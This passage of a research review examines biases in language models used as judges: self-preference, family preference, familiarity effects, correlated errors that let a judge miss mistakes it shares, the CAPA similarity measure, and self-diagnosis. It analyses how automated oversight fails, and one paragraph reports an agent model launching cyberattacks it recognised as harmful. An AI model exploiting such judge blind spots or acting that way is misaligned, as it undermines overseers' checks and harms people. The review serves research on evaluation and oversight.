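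Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, made that comparison. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one, and had eight models judge pairs of these answers. They began by measuring self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants:

bias = *P*(judge picks its own answer | people prefer it) − *P*(judge picks the other answer | people prefer the other)

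A judge scores zero if it agrees with people equally often whether they prefer its own answer or another model's. GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 comparisons where they preferred its answer (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other model's (42.5%). Its bias was therefore 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.52, the highest of the eight judges.

That figure may be somewhat too high. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, so the exceptions probably include many close calls and careless votes that even a fair judge would often disagree with.

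To find the cause of self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. In four of the six models they could test, lower perplexity increased an answer's chance of winning by more when the model judged than when people did. Several Llama models also showed this larger effect. In the first four models, when the difference in perplexity was the same, it mattered little whether the judge had written one of the answers. All the models gave their own answers lower perplexity on average, so the researchers suggest that self-preference is really a preference for familiar text.

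One of the four models, OASST-Pythia-12B, doesn't fit this explanation. It over-rewarded low-perplexity answers but slightly underrated its own, even though they had low perplexity. The analysis also leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities.

### Preference for related models

If models from one family write alike, familiarity should also make a judge favour its relatives. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four families of open models. A judge from each family compared the answers of every pair of families, in both orders:

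194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 verdicts

No judge saw its own answers. The obvious measure of bias is how much more often a judge supports its own family than the others, but this confuses bias with quality. Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the share of comparisons that family *c* wins when *j* is the judge:

*P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + γ(*j*, *c*)

Here *b*(*c*) is the general strength of the family's answers, and γ(*j*, *c*) is the extra support they get from this particular judge. If we compare one judge's support for different families, *b* remains in the result, so a judge from a strong family looks biased merely because it recognises good answers. Comparing different judges' support for the same family removes *b*.

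| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Corrected bias | Bias by the obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

Qwen gave the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, so the obvious measure makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look unbiased. After correcting for this difference, all four judges favoured their own family, by 6.7 percentage points on average.

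Text from the judges' own family was also more predictable to them. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for the same family and −1.38 for other families, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. Awuni and colleagues then estimated how much a shared family raises the odds that a judge prefers an answer, controlling for quality, length and style. A shared family multiplied the odds by 1.35 (coefficient 0.299). When they also controlled for the difference in likelihood, the multiplier fell to 1.12 (coefficient 0.116).

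Familiarity therefore accounts statistically for much of family preference, but it may not be the cause. A family's style could make its text more predictable and, separately, make the judge more likely to prefer it. Hidden differences in quality are a less likely explanation, because adding human quality ratings to the analysis barely changed the family coefficient. The judges were also unreliable. Reversing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

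### What familiarity leaves unexplained

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used tasks whose answers a computer can check. The judges marked each answer against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a test that the program had to pass.

The researchers looked only at tests that a program had failed and counted how often the judge marked them as passed. They divided the judge's error rate on its own programs by its average error rate on programs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures and 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of 20. The ratios still ranged from 5.5 to 12.3 when the researchers compared GPT-5 with three other strong models, whose mistakes may also be harder to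 spot, and used only tests that both programs had failed.

If familiarity fully explained the bias, the ratio should be close to 1 among texts of similar perplexity. Pombal and colleagues checked this for nine open models. In the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on an instruction-following test. Only the first shows a large bias, and its 95% confidence interval is wide (1.10 to 2.61). Perplexity can also vary a good deal within that quarter, so the judges' own answers may still have been the most familiar ones in it.

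Self-preference was more closely related to whether a judge recognised its own work. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. The ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 on the medical conversations, and 1.16 and 1.09 on the instructions. A model may recognise its own text partly because the text is easy to predict, so these results don't exclude familiarity as a cause. A judge may also pass faulty code because it repeats the misunderstanding that produced the fault (see the next section).

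*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling a text as the judge's own or as someone else's is enough to shift its score. Familiar wording cannot explain this shift, because the text stays the same and only the stated author changes. The judges' preference for their own work was no longer significant after the study controlled for quality and for how strict each judge was.

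Models' preference for their own text may also be a small part of a shared preference for model-written text. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models' additional preference for their own text was 1.9 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experiment would probably have detected a preference of 3.4 points or more.

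The reanalysis doesn't include perplexity, but a shared preference is compatible with the familiarity hypothesis. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that post-training made largely the same stories more predictable to models from two families (correlations of 0.68 and 0.80). Text that is familiar to one chatbot is therefore often familiar to others.

### Do better models judge more fairly?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all the answers out of ten, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in similar pairs written by other models.

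Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most strongly, choosing them 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most strongly, choosing its own only 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.

More capable models were not consistently fairer. Thirteen of the 20 could pick the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured their own answers, four favoured other models' answers and three were nearly neutral. However, this method compares one judge's verdicts on different texts, the same kind of comparison that made the obvious measure above misleading. If LongCat's answers have an appeal that the quality scores missed, the method would count the effect of that appeal as bias.

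Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, found less bias in larger models. They measured bias as the share of wins a judge gave its own answers minus the share that a group of three strong models gave the same answers. The difference was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter model. But a judge that guesses gives itself half of the wins, so if its answers deserve only one win in ten, it will appear to favour them by 40 points. The smallest model's answers were compared with those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, so its result may reflect little more than guessing.

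Prompts and rewriting can reduce the bias without retraining the judge. Yang and colleagues had four biased judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, but one judge, LongCat, improved by 69.9% and the other three improved much less on average. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first did not reliably help and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

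Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. In one test, the self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, which suggests that much of the bias depends on style. However, the rewriting model may have its own biases, and a judge that sees only rewritten text cannot assess the original wording.

### Pre-training or post-training?

Chen and colleagues found self-preference in models that had only been pre-trained, so post-training is not its only source. In one comparison, self-preference was 25.6 points for the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B and 0.2 points for the chat version. Guessing could again account for some of the 25.6 points.

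Nik Khah and Bahreini separated the two stages more carefully. They followed two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training and had each version judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family. For an average pair, the difference in predictability made the pre-trained OLMo-2 about 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose the more predictable story. After post-training, the figure was 2.8 points. Zephyr had no clear preference for predictable stories at any stage. The stories came from only ten prompts, so the experiment could have missed a further shift of up to 2.7 points for an average pair.

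Post-training had a larger effect on the models' writing. OLMo-2's stories became 7% to 9% less surprising per token to a model from the other family, and Zephyr's became 24% to 25% less surprising. Post-training data can also make families more or less alike. When Chen and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen base model on the same dialogues, the resulting models had self-preference of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' own chat versions.

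Such differences in style can decide a verdict. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first said that, as a language model, it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 gave only a list. The user preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 as judge preferred its own. Few web pages open with such a disclaimer, so GPT-4 almost certainly learned it in post-training.

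Most plausibly, a general preference for predictable wording, where it exists, comes from pre-training, and post-training creates many of the habits that make one chatbot's text familiar to related models. Only the general preference is an inherited bias. It was small in OLMo-2 and absent in Zephyr, but both models have 7 billion parameters and judged only fiction. No study has yet measured how much pre-training and post-training each contribute in large current judges.

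### Harmful text in familiar prose and harmless text in dialect

If the familiarity hypothesis is right, a judge of quality will overrate false health advice written in the style of a hospital leaflet, because leaflets are common in training text. None of these studies tested this prediction. They compared ordinary answers, stories, descriptions and computer programs, and did not vary the style of a harmful claim.

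The prediction is less clear for a guard model, which does not have to choose the better of two texts. A slur or myth that appeared often in pre-training may be predictable to the model and also easy for it to recognise. To test this, researchers could write the same harmful claim in several styles and compare a guard's verdicts with the perplexity of each version.

If the hypothesis is right, judges should score harmless text in an unfamiliar dialect too low. The closest test compared languages rather than dialects. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined how M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge, chose between answers in English and Chinese. The judge's preference had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log-perplexity between the answers, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the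 judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

A judge might therefore penalise a dialect for reasons that perplexity does not capture, such as an association between the dialect and poor writing. Comparing verdicts on the same answer in standard English and in Scots would measure the whole penalty, but these studies did not include dialects. (A later section covers what corpus filters do to African American Language.)

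## Why a judge misses the mistakes it would make itself

Familiar wording can make a judge overrate an answer. A judge can also pass a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. How often this happens depends on the judge's accuracy and on how much its errors overlap with those of the model it evaluates.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. The judge answers the same questions, also gets 100 wrong, and approves the model's answer whenever the two answers match. If their errors are independent, the judge is wrong on 10% of the questions the model got wrong, so it misses 10 of the model's 100 errors.

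In practice, models tend to err on the same questions. The correlation between two sets of errors, φ, is 0 when they are independent and rises towards 1 as they coincide. If *p* is the model's error rate and *q* the judge's, both err on this share of the questions:

*P*(both err) = *pq* + φ · √( *p*(1 − *p*) · *q*(1 − *q*) )

If the model and the judge each have an error rate of 0.1 and their errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.4, the probability that both are wrong on the same item is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046. Over 1,000 items, the model makes 100 errors, and the judge misses the 46 that it shares.

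| | Independent errors | φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the judge approves (of 100) | 10 | 46 |
| Right answers the judge rejects (of 900) | 90 | 54 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 98.8% | 94.8% |

The judge's accuracy is 90% in both cases.

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. Among the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average was 0.39, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. At those extremes, the judge in the example would miss 24% or 64% of the model's errors. (A later section covers what this does to a panel of judges.)

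Making the judge more accurate helps less if its errors stay correlated with the model's. If the judge's error rate fell to 5% and φ stayed at 0.4, the judge would still miss 31% of the model's errors, compared with 5% if the errors were independent.

### Checking an answer and finding one

The judge in the example only compares answers, so it cannot catch an error it shares. Real judges read an answer and often the reasoning behind it. Applying the formula to them assumes that a judge that would make an error on an item also accepts the same error from another model.

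A judge can catch mistakes it would make itself, because checking is sometimes easier than answering. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians marked every step of 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent competition problems. Only 4 of Claude's 72 solutions were fully correct, but as a judge of all 200 it had a balanced accuracy of 78%. Its published scores imply that it judged 98% of one class of solutions correctly and 59% of the other. The 59% is almost certainly the share of flawed solutions it caught, because weak judges in the study erred by approving too much. If Claude had passed every kind of error it could make, it would have caught far fewer. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 caught only about 14% of incorrect steps.

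Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as judges of their own answers, answers from models in the same family and answers from unrelated models. The answers were to nine sets of problems with known solutions. Judges that were better at solving the problems approved more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

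Lu and colleagues also measured how much a judge improves a model's output by subtracting the share of all answers that are right from the share of approved answers that are right. In the example above, this gain is 8.8 percentage points when errors are independent and 4.8 when they are correlated. The real judges' gain was smallest when they checked their own work and largest when they checked the work of models from another family.

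Part of the reason may be that some models check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When a model checks its work this way, the errors left in its final answer are the ones it missed. The assumption is therefore too strict for judges that reason about an answer, but it is closer to true when the answer is their own.

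### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the published results of two leaderboards to measure how often models choose the same wrong option in a multiple-choice test.

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if they picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |

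The expected rate is lower for HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four. Both rates are easy to exceed, because people who write exams try to make some wrong options tempting. Two students who had never met would probably also agree more often than chance.

Models from the same developer agreed on more of their shared errors, by 2.2 points on Helm and 6.6 on HuggingFace. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace, the only leaderboard that lists architecture. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rose by 5 points on HuggingFace and 13.5 on Helm, where the effect was much larger than that of a shared developer.

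Two models from different developers may still be related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them, but such close agreement is hard to explain if the models are unrelated.

Choosing a judge from another family may also help less than the lower correlation suggests. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how often pairs drawn from 15 open models accept the same false claim, using two kinds of simple classifier to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one kind, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within them. With the other kind,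 the share was higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Lower correlation had a limited effect because the term *pq* in the formula does not depend on it and made up roughly half of the shared errors. Some families in the test also had less accurate models, which offset part of the benefit of diversity.

### Inflated and deflated scores

Kim and colleagues next used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for all the other models. The judges scored models less accurate than themselves too high, especially those from the same developer, and scored more accurate models too low.

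As an invented example, suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 correctly. The judge is wrong on 5 of those 60, so it marks the weaker model's right answers as wrong. Both are wrong on 15 other questions, and on 9 of these they give the same wrong answer, which the judge marks as right. The judge therefore gives the weaker model a score of 60 − 5 + 9 = 64 instead of 60.

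A stronger model answers 90 questions correctly, but the judge gets 13 of those questions wrong and marks the model's answers incorrect. The model and the judge are both wrong on 7 other questions, and on 4 of these they give the same wrong answer, which the judge marks correct. The stronger model therefore scores 90 − 13 + 4 = 81, and its measured lead over the weaker model is 17 points instead of the true 30.

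These judges never saw the other models' reasoning, so the experiment shows what happens if a judge always accepts the errors it shares. A judge that reads and checks an argument might distort the scores less.

### CAPA

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges that read free-text answers favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. They needed a measure of similarity other than simple agreement, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right.

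Their measure, called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from their accuracy:

CAPA = ( *c*ₒ − *c*ₑ ) / ( 1 − *c*ₑ )

The observed agreement, *c*ₒ, is the probability that the two models choose the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. For one question, it is the sum over all options of the first model's probability times the second's, and *c*ₒ is the average over all questions. The expected agreement is

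*c*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) · *m*

where *a* and *b* are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and *m* is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). This is how often they would agree if they erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

Take two questions with three options each, of which the first is correct. On question 1, both models give the options probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. On question 2, both give 0.2, 0.8 and 0, so they share a mistake. The agreement on each question is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so *c*ₒ = 0.68. Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.5, so

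*c*ₑ = 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375

CAPA = (0.68 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.49

If the second model instead prefers the third option on question 2, with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8, the agreement on that question falls to 0.04, *c*ₒ falls to 0.36, and CAPA becomes −0.02. The models still get the same question wrong, but they make different mistakes, so their CAPA is about the same as that of independent models. An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each answer is right, so it would give both pairs a perfect 1.

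### Judges and similar models

Goel and colleagues selected 8,707 exam questions that make sense with or without answer options, and had 39 models answer them in both forms. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

The correlation between the scores a judge gave and its similarity to the models it scored averaged 0.84 across judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

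Most of that correlation could come from ability, because good models deserve high scores and also resemble a good judge more closely. Goel and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which remove what accuracy can predict from both the scores and the similarity. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for three smaller judges, so similarity accounts for between 12% and 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained.

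Familiar wording could also explain this preference. Models that make similar mistakes may also write in similar ways, and a judge may prefer their answers for that reason. Goel and colleagues point out that proving a causal effect would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

### Better models, more similar errors

Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so the problem may not shrink as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's CAPA with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups had higher similarity on both benchmarks they used. Similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so question difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

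CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. In the example above, two identical models scored only 0.49 because each spread its probability over two options. If better models are more confident, their CAPA will rise even if their top answers become no more alike. Goel and colleagues repeated the analysis using only each model's top answer, and similarity still rose with accuracy, so confidence cannot fully explain the rise.

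All these models date from 2024 or earlier. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of 15 more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation averaged 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one, and was slightly higher between models from the same family. Current models still share many errors, but these figures cannot show whether the trend has continued, because Chen used a different measure and did not apply it to older models.

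Chen also measured how often every model fails. In a larger test, all 67 models got 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%). Some of these problems may have faulty answer keys that mark correct answers as wrong. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. But when Chen removed the options from 79 of them and asked for free-text answers, every model failed on 10 (12.7%). With four options and dozens of models, at least one usually guesses correctly. Most studies of shared errors use multiple-choice tests, so they may understate how often all available judges would fail on open questions.

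Other recent results are mixed. In an exploratory check, Ding (2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*) found that GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks between Claude and Gemini, the two best models in the test, and an average correlation of 0.90 among a group of weaker models. The low correlation between the best models runs against the trend, but it comes from a single pair.

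### Judges of a different design

A judge that works differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this in September and October 2026 with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. The paper compared both with three ordinary language-model judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on essays, dialogues and chatbot replies that people had already rated.

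The researchers took the 12 errors in which Jev was most confident from each of seven sets of ratings, 84 in total, and checked the three other judges' verdicts on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. To estimate how often this would happen if the judges erred independently, the researchers counted how often each judge gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human rating, which was 50.3% of the time. For the Decider's most confident errors, the other judges repeated the wrong answer 86.5% of the time, compared with an estimated 47.9% if errors were independent.

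These are extreme cases. Across all of Jev's errors, repetition was 9 to 34 points more frequent than expected, depending on the set. Many of the confident errors may not be errors. Several people had rated 72 of the 84 items, and they disagreed with each other on 62 of those. If a rating is close to random, five judges that share a reasonable opinion will all be marked wrong whenever the rating happens to differ from it.

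The judges also shared a tendency to give low ratings. On a set of essays by English learners, people put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language-model judges put at most 4.2% there. The human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' instructions did not mention. The Decider was less strict, and one version of it matched the human ratings about as well as the raters matched one another (51.0% against 51.4%). The researchers have no explanation for the difference, but it shows that a judge can avoid at least one of the shared faults.

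### Where shared errors come from

Models may share mistakes because they were trained on much of the same web text. If a myth appears on thousands of pages and its correction on a few, models from several developers may all learn the myth. None of these studies changed the pre-training text to test this, and most developers don't publish theirs.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for models from different developers before and after post-training. It rose from 0.04 to 0.17 between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.02 to 0.16 between Falcon3 and Mistral 7B. Similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among chat models than among pre-trained ones. The researchers suggest these increases occur because developers use similar dialogues in post-training. Post-training can also make a model more confident, which raises CAPA by itself. Even so, the low values for the pre-trained versions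 are hard to reconcile with the idea that web text alone accounts for shared errors.

Synthetic data can pass errors directly from one model to another. The code that Perplexity released for training the Decider uses an OpenAI model related to GPT-5.6 Luna to label synthetic examples. Luna was one of the judges that made the same errors as the Decider. Perplexity doesn't say how many examples came from this source. HarmFormer, which was trained on GPT-4o's labels, may have picked up errors in the same way.

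The multiple-choice format may also contribute to shared errors. Ding shuffled the answer options and found that part of the models' apparent confidence depended on an option's position. Two models that tend to choose the same letter would make some of the same errors even if they shared no false beliefs.

Wrong or ambiguous labels make models appear to share errors, and the effect grows as models improve. Suppose that 2% of a test's answers are wrong, that two models always disagree with those wrong answers, and that their real errors are independent. If each model gets 30% of the other questions wrong, the correlation between their apparent errors is about 0.04. If each gets only 2% of them wrong, the correlation is about 0.5, because about half of each model's apparent errors now come from wrong answers in the test. This could explain part of the trend towards more similar errors. It cannot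 explain all shared errors, because Gorbett and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.28 in models' written verdicts on simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventty-two", that had almost no labelling mistakes.

These causes can act together, and the studies cannot separate their effects, so a correlation of 0.4 does not measure the size of an inherited bias. A judge misses a shared error whatever its origin, but the origin matters when choosing a remedy. Changing the post-training dialogues could reduce errors that come from post-training but might not remove a false belief learned from web text.

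### From exam questions to harm

The arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no judgement, including whether a text is harmful, as long as there is a standard for the right verdict. For a guard model, the relevant correlation is measured on harmful items only. A correlation over all items mixes missed harm with false alarms, and two guards could raise the same false alarms but miss different kinds of harm.

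Findings about exam questions apply best to harms that depend on facts. A model that has learned the wrong dose of a medicine may recommend it, and a judge that has learned the same wrong dose may call the advice safe. Rao and Callison-Burch included a set of chatbot replies about health. On the Decider's most confident errors in that set, 44% of the other judges' verdicts were wrong in the same way, compared with an expected 25%.

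The assumption behind the arithmetic is weaker when a model writes something harmful on request. A model that writes a racist joke may be following an instruction rather than making a mistake, and may recognise the joke as racist when asked to judge it. A judge that shares a base model with the writer may therefore still recognise the harm. The risk is greater when the model does not recognise the text as harmful, as with some of the hateful sentences about women in Wang and Song's experiment.

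The exact percentages for exam questions do not apply to verdicts on harm. An exam question has one correct answer and a few wrong ones, while people disagree about where harm begins, and the moderation systems that Fasching and Lelkes compared also differed on this. Models' verdicts on harm may therefore be less alike than their answers to exam questions.

Subjective ratings are also harder to study. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' deviations from human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65. But every model was compared with the same human ratings, so an odd human rating would make all the models look wrong in the same direction. A study of harm ratings would have the same problem unless several people rated each item.

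Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that needs no labels. It presents a claim and its opposite separately, and a judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two judges accept both, they share an error. The researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes and tested three sets of texts. Of the claims that two models both accepted, 8% to 37% were false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% false. It cannot detect a false belief that two judges hold consistently, such as when both accept that a dangerous remedy is safe and reject that it is dangerous.

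## Whether a model can detect its own biases

A developer could ask a model whether a text is harmful, false or slanted, even if the same model wrote it, instead of looking for contradictions between verdicts. If the answers were reliable, self-screening would need no second model and few human labels.

### The case for self-screening

Recognising bias in a finished text can be easier for a model than avoiding it while writing. A model writes one token at a time, and a harmless opening can lead to a sentence whose most probable ending is a stereotype. A model checking the finished sentence can use all of it and has only to judge whether it is biased. Harmful training text may even help with detection, since a model that had seen no racist jokes in training might not recognise one.

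Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested this idea on models that had gone through pre-training only. They used four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and two sizes of Google's T5. They gave the model a text in quotation marks, asked "Does the above text contain a threat?", and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

*P*(threat) = *P*("Yes") / ( *P*("Yes") + *P*("No") )

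If "Yes" has a probability of 0.12 and "No" of 0.04, the result is 0.75. The researchers call this self-diagnosis.

The test texts were sentences GPT-2 had written. For each of six attributes, including threats, profanity and attacks on people's identity, the researchers took the 10,000 sentences that Google's Perspective API rated most likely to have the attribute and the 10,000 it rated least likely. They used Perspective's scores as the correct answers. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance. Average accuracy was 72.7% for the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and 87.3% for T5, with 11 billion.

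T5 was checking another model's text, so only the GPT-2 results come close to strict self-screening. The test also left out most borderline sentences, and the researchers needed 2,000 labelled examples to choose the cut-off between yes and no. Perspective makes mistakes too. The largest GPT-2's toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.64 with Perspective's, close to the 0.65 for human ratings in an earlier, smaller test. Even so, pre-training had evidently taught these models something about which text is harmful.

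Self-debiasing uses that knowledge while the model is writing. The researchers run the model twice at each step, once on the text so far (*x*) and once on the same text after a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat" (together, *x*⁺). The added sentence encourages the model to write the unwanted kind of text, so the words to avoid become more likely. For each possible next word *w*, the method calculates

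Δ(*w*) = *P*(*w*|*x*) − *P*(*w*|*x*⁺)

and then changes the word's probability:

*P*_new(*w*|*x*) ∝ α(Δ(*w*)) · *P*(*w*|*x*)

The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. The function α gives a number between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, α is 1 when Δ is zero or positive, which leaves the word alone, and 0 when Δ is negative, which rules the word out.

Suppose that after "The new neighbours are" a model gives "friendly" a probability of 0.30 and "vermin" 0.05 (invented numbers). Adding a sentence about hateful language in front lowers "friendly" to 0.10 and raises "vermin" to 0.40. Δ is then 0.20 for "friendly" and −0.35 for "vermin", and the simplest rule removes "vermin" because its Δ is negative. If no other word became more likely, "friendly" rises to 0.30 / 0.95 = 0.32. A gentler α would make "vermin" less likely without ruling it out.

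Self-debiasing works only because the model can produce hateful text when prompted to. Someone also has to name the fault in advance, since the added sentence must describe it. Schick and colleagues report that the method made biased text less likely but by no means eliminated it.

More recently, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) found in October that an Anthropic model working as an agent often launched cyberattacks in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Asking a model a separate question can therefore reveal knowledge that did not govern its actions.

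### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

A model may know enough to correct an error and still leave it in its own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measures how often this happens by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. In Tsui's example, the error is the answer 3 to the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" The model corrected the error when it was in the user's message but not when it was in its own reply.

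The self-correction blind spot compares the model's accuracy in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − *P*(correct | error in its own reply) / *P*(correct | error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. A drop from 80% to 28%, for example, is a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, on tests ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. It was similar (62.8%) for logic and object tracking. Two commercial models had somewhat smaller blind spots, with 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

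Tsui inserted most of these errors instead of using mistakes the models had made themselves. This makes the comparison more controlled, but inherited faults are a model's own. In a separate test, Tsui collected mathematical and factual errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so presenting a model's own mistakes as someone else's helps with only a small share. For the rest, a model may not have known the right answer, or may have failed to use what it knew.

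The blind spot for inserted errors seems to come mainly from post-training. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in collections of training dialogues. In five collections for ordinary chatbots, at least half of the examples contained no such word. In two collections generated by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained a model on 5,306 examples of error correction, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. These remedies don't prove what caused the blind spot, but a lack of knowledge can't explain errors that a model corrects after one extra word. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so they may have smaller blind spots of this kind.

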